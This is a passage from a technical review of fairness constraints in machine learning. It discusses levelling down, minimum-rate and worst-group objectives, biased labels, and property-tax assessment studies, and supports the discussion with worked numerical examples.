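A method that only minimised errors would not produce this outcome if it could set separate thresholds and the groups were otherwise alike. Black patients are 9% of the total, so the formula above would raise their rate by about 18 points and lower the white rate by about 2. The harm in this example is so large because the limit on false alarms stops the Black patients' rate from rising. The kidney-failure models had a related problem, because reducing the gap for Asian patients meant finding fewer cases overall.

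### Tests on census income data

The introductory example in Fairlearn's documentation trains decision trees on census income data with the method of Agarwal and colleagues. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran it three times, to equalise positive rates, true positive rates and then true negative rates between men and women. Each time, the lower rate rose and the higher one fell. Men's rates fell on the first two measures, and women's fell on the third.

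They had first increased the maximum depth of the trees from 4 to 10 so that the models could treat men and women differently. A logistic regression with few features may be unable to treat groups differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider models with this limitation more worrying, because a gap can then close while both groups' rates rise or both fall. Both rates can also fall when the model can use group membership, as happened with the prejudice remover.

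In another experiment, they set separate thresholds for men and women and traced the best available combinations of accuracy and demographic parity. Men's positive rate fell steadily as the gap narrowed. The size of the gap alone does not show this fall, and Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that papers usually report only the gap. Reporting each group's rate before and after the gap is narrowed would make levelling down visible.

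### A minimum rate for every group

Their alternative is to require a minimum rate in every group. Goethals and colleagues write it as a limit h on some harm, such as the fraction of a group that a lender rejects or the fraction of its cancers that a test misses:

minimise the average loss, subject to (harm in group g) ≤ h for every group g

A penalty version would add λ × max(0, r − rate of group g) for each group, where r is the minimum rate. This term is zero for any group above the minimum, so lowering that group's rate would not reduce the penalty.

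On the census data, raising the minimum positive rate increased women's rate until it matched men's, after which both rose together. Accuracy fell a long way as the rates approached 100%, because more than 75% of the people had a low income. Setting a minimum true negative rate gave a similar pattern. Mittelstadt and colleagues used the training data because the test results were noisier, so these results do not show how well a minimum rate holds for new people.

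Mittelstadt and colleagues also compared three ways to help women. Ordinary demographic parity raised women's rate and lowered men's. Raising women's rate to men's original rate also achieved parity, but with lower accuracy. Raising women's rate only as far as ordinary parity did, without changing men's decisions, was more accurate than ordinary parity but left a gap. The same pattern holds in the simple model above. With two equal groups, raising the lower rate by ten points reduces accuracy by 0.5 points, and also lowering the higher rate by ten points reduces it by another 0.5.

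#### The price in extra positive predictions

Accuracy falls more with a shared model. This table compares four objectives for the lender, with 10,000 applicants, 5% of them in the minority group. For the minimum rate, it shows the most accurate rule that doesn't use random choice.

| Objective | Majority approved | Minority approved | Accuracy | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average log loss | 60% | 20% | 80% | 5,800 |
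| Equal average scores | 50% | 50% | 65% | 5,000 |
| At least half of each group approved | 80% | 60% | 73.7% | 7,900 |
| Lowest log loss in the worst-off group | 60% | 20% | 80% | 5,800 |

The minimum rate gives the minority more loans than parity does, with higher accuracy, and neither group's approval rate falls. But the lender must make 2,100 more loans than under the original model, only 200 of them to the minority, and about 65% of the new borrowers default. If the lender could lower the threshold for the minority alone, it would need to make only those 200 extra loans.

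Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, measured the cost of a minimum true positive rate on photographs of celebrities. They used neural networks to predict 26 attributes. Here is the average accuracy when the rate had to reach a given minimum for both men and women:

| Minimum true positive rate | One threshold for everyone | Thresholds based on inferred gender |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
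| 75% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 81.8% |

The advantage of adjusting the groups separately grows as the minimum rises, at least when a model can infer gender as easily as it can from a face.

A minimum rate doesn't rule out all levelling down. Delaney and colleagues note that a group well above the minimum can still lose true positives if the original thresholds were not the most accurate ones. Their software therefore has an optional setting that prevents positive rates from falling.

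#### Minimum rates in very small groups

A minimum true positive rate is hard to check in very small groups. Suppose there are five groups, each with 50 truly positive members and a real true positive rate of 60%. The lowest of the five measured rates will be about 52% on average, by chance. A minimum of 60% would then force changes that no group needs. When a model separates positives from negatives poorly in a small group, reaching a high minimum may also require predicting positive for nearly everyone in that group.

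### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, also called minimax fairness, minimises the highest average loss of any group:

minimise the largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …)

This differs from a minimum rate because it concerns prediction errors. In the lender example it changes nothing, because both groups have a log loss of 0.423 and no other weights would lower either one. The minority's approval rate therefore stays at 20%.

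Worst-group training matters more when a shared linear model can't fit both groups well. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a case with two features, one of which predicts the label in opposite directions in the two groups. The paper proves that the linear classifier with the lowest worst-group error gives that feature zero weight.

For example, suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each label, and the averages for the two labels are 2 and −2 on the conflicting feature and 1 and −1 on the other. A classifier fitted to the majority alone is wrong about 1% of the time in the majority and 91% of the time in the minority. The worst-group classifier is wrong 16% of the time in both. With a 5% minority, overall accuracy falls from 94% to 84%. The minority's share doesn't appear in the worst-group objective, so a minority of 0.1% would raise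 the majority's error rate by the same amount.

Giving a small group this much influence doesn't provide more information about it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), which analyzes linear regression, separates the weight given to a group's errors from the amount of data available about that group. Collecting more data on a small group can improve predictions for it without increasing its weight. Increasing the weight instead makes the model sensitive to a few people, as the penalties on error rates do.

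If the worst-off group has already reached the best result that the data allow, improving predictions for anyone else does not lower the objective in worst-group training. *M²FGB* (2025), which trains a series of decision trees, addresses this by adding the largest group loss to the average loss over everyone, so better predictions for the other groups still lower the objective.

#### Harder groups and wasteful models

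Some groups also have higher losses because their outcomes are harder to predict. *Maximin Relative Improvement* therefore compares each group's improvement over a simple baseline with the best improvement that the same kind of model could achieve for that group alone. In its linear-regression example, minimising the worst group's loss gives one group a little under half of its achievable improvement and the other 84%. Maximising the smaller of these two shares instead gives each group about 73%.

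Another argument for worst-group training is that it avoids unnecessary loss. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other weights could lower one group's loss without raising another's. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, trained logistic regression on three samples of US employment records, with a penalty for treating similar people differently. As they increased the penalty, the models moved well away from Pareto efficiency, so other weights could have lowered the loss for men or women without raising it for the other group.

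Worst-group training with a penalty on large weights, as in their experiments, has a single best solution, which must be Pareto-efficient because any other model at least as good for every group would also be a solution. Tanji and colleagues search the efficient models for the one that scores best on a chosen fairness measure. In their experiments, this improved the measure more than worst-group training did, without lowering test accuracy.

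But by this standard, only the lender's original model is efficient. Every model that approves a larger share of the minority has a higher log loss in both groups. Someone who thinks a 20% approval rate is unfair has to accept some inefficiency or measure each group's interests by something other than log loss.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) measure each group's rejections in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. They prove that with separate thresholds for each group, raising the weight on the worst-off group's rejections never lowers any group's approval rate. Raising the weight on the absolute difference in rejections between groups instead can lower the advantaged group's approval rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same contrast on the census data.

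### When levelling down may be justified

Some philosophers value equality for its own sake, so they consider a levelled-down result better in at least one respect, even if nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that most egalitarians also care about people's welfare and would rarely accept the result overall. They add that levelling down can be insulting as well as wasteful. For example, Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them.

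Levelling down can also be a way to press for change. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage, and supporters of equal marriage welcomed this. A developer could similarly make a model worse for its best-served customers to push a company into fixing it for others. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify levelling down, but find that researchers who train fair models hardly ever give them.

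A fairness rule can also value equality and still rule out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a minimum outcome for each group. But *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that requiring only that the same share of each group be above a threshold still allows that share to fall in every group.

#### When resources are fixed

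If the number of positive decisions is fixed, one group can gain only if another loses. Suppose the lender can afford 5,800 loans, as many as the original model approves. Equalizing approval rates at 58% would then move 190 loans from the majority to the minority. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection doesn't apply here, because the minority receives the loans the majority loses.

Goethals and colleagues prove that under such a limit, raising the lowest rate as far as possible makes the rates equal. As long as one group has a higher rate, the decision-maker can raise the lowest rate by moving places from that group to the group with the lowest rate. A minimum rate set as high as resources allow therefore gives the same result as demographic parity.

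A system can close a gap by giving out less, unless the total is fixed. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as housing and jobs. The system improved the measures in the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads, which the measures did nothing to prevent. The paper recommends that future rules address levelling down explicitly, and cites simulations in which the risk remained unless the total number of ads shown was kept from falling.

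#### When a positive prediction does harm

A lower positive rate can benefit a group. If a model predicts reoffending, defendants are better off with a negative prediction, so closing a gap by lowering the higher false positive rate helps the group that was worse off. Fewer false positives can also help patients, because a false alarm can lead to unnecessary surgery.

Loans can harm borrowers too. In Valdrighi and colleagues' model, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A loan lowers the score on average if the chance of repayment is below

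(points lost by defaulting) / (points gained by repaying + points lost by defaulting)

If repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 100, the score rises on average only when the chance of repaying is above 67%. The applicants whom the lender newly approves under the minimum rate have a 35% chance of repaying, so their scores would fall by 47.5 points on average.

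## Cases where fairness cost little or accuracy rose

Closing a gap between groups barely changed accuracy in the bar-exam data, and the best kidney-failure model closed two of three gaps without losing accuracy. But accuracy is an insensitive measure in both cases because nearly everyone has the same label. Better evidence that fairness reduces performance only slightly comes from public programmes with a fixed number of places, where each wasted place lowers measured performance.

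### Public programmes with limited places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such problems in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Three came from their work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers.

| Prediction | Records | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
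|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail (Kansas) | 61,192 | 12% | 500 | White, Black and Hispanic people |
| Housing violation (San Jose) | 4,593 | 43% | 500 | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Dropping out of school (El Salvador) | 801,242 | 25% | 10,000 | Students old for their grade, and others |
| School project not funded | 210,310 | 24% | 1,000 | High-poverty schools, and others |

They trained logistic regressions, random forests, boosted models and decision trees without any fairness term, then divided the places between the groups to equalize true positive rates. They tested the result on data from a later period and judged the models by precision, the share of selected cases that are truly positive.

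Before the adjustment, the true positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail data, and the disparity reached 250% in the school data. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities. Precision changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four problems, and no change was statistically significant.

Precision is a stricter test here than ordinary accuracy. In El Salvador, one point of precision is 100 of the 10,000 places. Giving those places to the wrong students adds 200 errors, because 100 students are selected wrongly and 100 others are missed. With about 300,000 students a year, that would lower accuracy by less than 0.07 points.

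The loss is small because places move between people near the threshold, whose risks are similar. Suppose a programme moves 50 of its 500 places from people with a 45% chance of returning to jail to people with a 40% chance. On average, it reaches 2.5 fewer people in need, which lowers precision by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when places are scarce, true positives are common on both sides of the threshold, so few places have to move. They expect larger losses when places are plentiful, or when the features predict much worse for one group.

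Hispanic people made up 11% of the jail data, and the researchers resampled the data to vary this share from 5% to 38%. Adjusting one model for everyone worked well even when the group was small. Choosing the best model for each group separately left larger gaps when the Hispanic share was below about 20%. The likely cause is that the second method overfits. It overestimates the precision of the model it chooses and gives the small group too few places. The search for penalty weights in the kidney data also risked overfitting.

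These results support group-aware rules but provide little evidence about fairness penalties. Rodolfa and colleagues also trained a model on the jail data using Zafar and colleagues' constraint on missed cases. Its 500 highest-scoring people were no more balanced than those of an unconstrained model, because constraining decisions at one threshold does not guarantee balance at another.

### The price of fairness on six data sets

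Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017), did put the fairness term into training, with both linear and logistic regression. They defined a measure for comparing data sets:

price of fairness at α = (lowest error when unfairness is at most α times its original level) / (lowest error with no limit)

A price of 1.05 at α = 0.5 means that halving the unfairness raises the error by 5%. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, and in logistic regression the prediction is a probability.

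Their individual penalty, like the later penalty of Do and colleagues, compares pairs of people from different groups. If the outcome is a number, pairs with similar outcomes count most. Their group penalty averages the differences in score before squaring, so differences in opposite directions cancel.

| Data set | Model | Records | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic | 32,561 | 33% |
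| COMPAS | Logistic | 3,373 | 43% |
| Credit card default | Logistic | 30,000 | 40% |
| Law school | Logistic | 27,478 | 44% |
| Crime rates of communities | Linear | 1,994 | 11% |
| Length of prison sentences | Linear | 5,969 | 6% |

As the fairness limit tightened, prediction error rose only mildly for COMPAS (minority share 43%) and prison sentences (6%), but steadily for law school (44%) and crime rates (11%). Group size clearly did not determine the increase. The type of model mattered more in some cases. For law school, the group penalty raised error much more for a shared model than for separate models for men and women.

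A low price of fairness can be misleading when the unconstrained model is weak. A constant prediction satisfies every fairness limit, so the price can't exceed the error of the best constant prediction divided by the error of the unconstrained model. If half of the labels are positive, the constant prediction has an error of 0.25. The maximum price is then 1.14 for a weak model with an error of 0.22 and 2.5 for a strong model with an error of 0.10. A price of 1.1 would remove almost three quarters of the weak model's improvement over the constant prediction, but only 7% of the strong model's. The low price for COMPAS may partly reflect how poorly its features predict reoffending.

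Berk and colleagues' claim that fairness always reduces accuracy may not hold if the labels are wrong. If the labels are correct, restricting the choice of models can't lower the minimum error on the training data.

### When past decisions were wrong

Labels are biased if they differ between groups in a way that the quality they are supposed to record does not. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of school grades, which may be higher in one group than in another for students with the same potential. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) notes that researchers still test fairness methods on data they assume to be clean.

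Suppose 5% of 10,000 job applicants belong to a minority group. Half of each group is qualified, and the qualified applicants can be identified exactly from the features. Past reviewers judged the majority correctly but wrongly marked 150 of the 250 qualified minority applicants as unqualified.

A model that can use group membership learns from these records that a qualified minority applicant has only a 40% chance of a positive label. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects the whole minority. Compare it with a model that approves every qualified applicant:

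| Model | Minority approved | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the records | 0% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Correct | 50% | 98.5% | 100% |

Demographic parity would favour the correct model. Someone who checks that model against the records would conclude that fairness lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, when it raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

A shared model would have avoided the problem here. Across both groups, 97% of qualified applicants have a positive label, so the majority's correct labels outweigh the minority's wrong ones. A shared model loses this protection if other features reveal who belongs to the minority.

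Equalized odds can make matters worse because it relies on the same faulty records. The correct model approves 150 of the 400 minority applicants whom the reviewers marked as unqualified, so its measured false positive rate is 37.5% in the minority and zero in the majority. A model that reproduced every past decision, including the wrong ones, would satisfy equalized odds.

#### A test with known true labels

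In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this argument with simulations, because real data sets rarely include unbiased labels. They generated some data from scratch. They also took the COMPAS data, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, and added biased labels for training.

One experiment compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones. The first penalized the squared difference between the groups' average probabilities. The second was a logistic regression with reweighted training examples. The third applied the first one's penalty to extra people whose labels were unknown, which is possible because demographic parity does not need labels.

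Measured against the biased labels, the fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one. Against the true labels they did better, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. (The score was F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate.)

In these tests, the true labels did not depend on the group. Wick and colleagues also used a version of COMPAS in which the groups' reoffending rates really differed. On that version, fairness lowered the score even when measured against the true labels, until the added label bias became large enough to outweigh the real difference.

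They then made the training data unrepresentative by including too few positive members of the protected group. The two fair methods that relied on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The penalty on unlabelled people kept the groups' positive rates nearly equal, because those people were a representative sample. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisited these results and disagreed about reweighting, concluding that it corrects this kind of selection bias but not label bias. The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers accepted the original paper for its ideas despite finding the experiments weak.

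#### The labels need separate evidence

In the hiring example, suppose instead that the reviewers were right, and only 100 of the 250 minority applicants who looked qualified really were. The records would be identical, and a parity penalty would push the model in the same direction, but it would add 50 errors instead of preventing 250. The penalty reduces a gap whatever caused it, so it can't provide evidence that the labels are biased.

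Wick and colleagues accept this, and leave it to practitioners to judge whether the groups are equal in a particular case. No amount of training on the old records can answer that question, but a small, inexpensive audit could. The employer could ask new reviewers, without telling them anyone's group, to reassess 50 of the 400 minority applicants marked as unqualified. If the original example is right, they should find about 19 qualified people, with a standard error of about seven percentage points on the rate. If the old decisions were right, they should find almost none.

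### Features that work less well for one group

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) also argue against judging a model by its accuracy on biased data, but they assume the labels are correct and the features are less informative about the disadvantaged group.

In one example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1 among people with the same group and qualification status. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well. Half of each group is qualified. The most accurate thresholds are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which give true positive rates of 97.7% and 93.3%.

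To equalise these rates without harming the advantaged group, the threshold for the disadvantaged group must also fall to 2. Its false positive rate then rises from 6.7% to 15.9%. Collecting another measurement for that group helps. In the example, this measurement averages 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified people, independently of the exam score:

| Information on the disadvantaged group | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with equal true positive rates |
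|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Exam score and new measurement | 94.3% | 92.7% |

The accuracy lost to fairness shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.6. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes a group's labels easier to separate only if it contains information about the label that the existing features do not.

They also prove that one can always construct an ideal data set on which the fair rule is the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would average 0 instead of 1, and the threshold of 2 would be right 97.7% of the time. This is a precise version of the idea that a fair model could be the best one in a fairer world. But because such a data set always exists, its existence is no evidence that the real data are distorted in that way.

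### What more data can and cannot fix

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, recommend finding out why a model does worse for one group before constraining it. They set aside biased labels and split each group's error into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that remains even for the best possible predictions from the available features. Only new features can reduce it.
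- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error from a model that can't fit the group well, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. A more flexible model can reduce it.
- **Variance** is the error from having a limited sample. More people can reduce it.

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the gaps in these three parts. If the groups differ in noise, no model can close the gap without new information or worse predictions for someone.

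For many methods, the error falls with the number of people n roughly as αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is a floor that adding people cannot lower. Suppose each group's error is 1/√n above a floor of 15%. With 9,500 majority members and 500 minority members, the errors are 16.0% and 19.5%. Raising the minority to 5,000 members lowers its error to 16.4%, and the gap almost disappears without either group losing accuracy. But if the minority's floor is 20%, a gap of more than five points remains even with 5,000 members, and researchers should then look for better features.

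This calculation assumes that each group's predictions improve with its own data. A shared linear model may not be flexible enough for that.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting cancer patients' deaths differed by as much as 20% between groups. They suggest looking for clusters of patients with especially large gaps to help identify where new measurements would be most useful.

New data must also come from the right people. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is called the selective labels problem. *Don't Throw it Away!* describes a common correction, which weights each observed person by 1 divided by their chance of being observed. If the lender approved only 5% of a certain type of applicant, each approved applicant counts 20 times, so a few repayments or defaults can change the model. This can make the correction very unstable for a small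 group that the lender has rarely approved.

#### When base rates differ

If the groups' base rates differ, demographic parity conflicts with accuracy even when the lender can predict every repayment perfectly. To equalise approval rates with the fewest errors, it would have to approve another 24% of the minority (the difference between the base rates), all of whom would default. With a minority share of 5%, accuracy would fall from 100% to 98.8%.

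That loss of 1.2 points is twice the 0.6 points that the group-aware rule lost with the original features. Better data makes the lender far more accurate, but parity then reduces accuracy by more, because the lender no longer has any doubtful applicants it can approve with little loss of accuracy.

With equalized odds, the conflict with accuracy can disappear as predictions improve. Until then, different base rates cause another conflict. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both of two groups. If half of the first group is truly positive, 89% of its positive predictions are right. If a fifth of the second group is truly positive, 67% of its positive predictions are right, so the same prediction means different things in the two groups. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that scores can't have the same meaning in every group while error rates are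 also equal, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

### Property tax assessments

The largest study in which accuracy and fairness improved together concerns property taxes. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of the 3,007 counties in the United States. Their models predict a home's sale price rather than a yes-or-no class. The researchers added no fairness penalty and changed only the information available to the models.

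US counties tax a home in proportion to its assessed value, which is supposed to match its market value. Assessors usually know less about a home than its buyer does, so their estimates tend towards the local average. They are often too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so the tax is regressive, meaning that owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their homes' value. By one measure, the tax was regressive in 98% of counties.

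Smith and colleagues measured accuracy by the average percentage error. In their main experiments, they measured fairness by dividing the average ratio of assessed value to price by the ratio of total assessed value to total price. Suppose a $100,000 home is assessed at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. The average ratio is 1.05 and the ratio of the totals is 0.96, so the measure is 1.09. A value above 1 indicates that owners of cheap homes pay too much of the tax.

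One experiment compared a linear model using three features of each property with a linear model using up to 12 more. The other used random forests, starting with the existing assessments and adding census data on each neighbourhood, such as education, income and unemployment. It excluded states that cap increases in assessed value. Smith and colleagues tested the models on the most recent year of sales.

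| Information added | Counties tested | Both measures changed significantly | Both improved | One improved, the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The two measures agree strikingly well, although most counties did not have significant changes in both. The census result is more useful in practice because it compares new models with the assessments counties already use.

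#### Why the two goals agreed

Another of the paper's fairness measures helps to explain the result. It is the slope of a line relating the logarithm of the ratio of assessed value to price to the logarithm of the price. A slope of zero means a proportional tax, and a negative slope a regressive one. For an ordinary least-squares model of log prices, the slope on the training data is exactly

slope = R² − 1

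where R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the model explains. If R² is 0.6, the slope is −0.4, and a home that costs twice as much has a ratio about 24% lower. If better data raises R² to 0.8, the difference falls to about 13%. For such a model, unfairness by this measure is simply the share of variation that it fails to explain, so greater accuracy necessarily brings greater fairness.

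A constant prediction always satisfies demographic parity, but in property taxation it is extremely regressive. Assessing every home at the same value gives a slope of −1, so a property tax model cannot achieve fairness by ignoring the features.

For other models, accuracy and fairness often improve together, but not always. Smith and colleagues show that a model can become more accurate and less fair if its predictions become much less varied. Appeals against property tax assessments can have a similar effect. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as those in the cheapest fifth. Correcting only their excessive assessments makes assessments more accurate on average, but shifts more of the tax onto cheap homes.

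Smith and colleagues therefore say that whether accuracy and fairness trade off depends on the domain. Property tax is meant to be proportional to a home's price, so a perfect prediction of price is also perfectly fair. Current assessments are also poor enough to leave room to improve both accuracy and fairness. The researchers accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use the best available methods, or under other definitions of fairness.

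The sale prices that Smith and colleagues use as labels may also be biased. They cite research that found appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. If discrimination also lowers sale prices, a model that predicts those prices accurately will reproduce its effects. A lower tax assessment, however, benefits the owner. Adding census data lowered assessments on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, although race was not among the features. Smith and colleagues argue that this makes the tax fairer even if the sale prices are unfair, because the owners had been paying tax on more than their homes could sell for.
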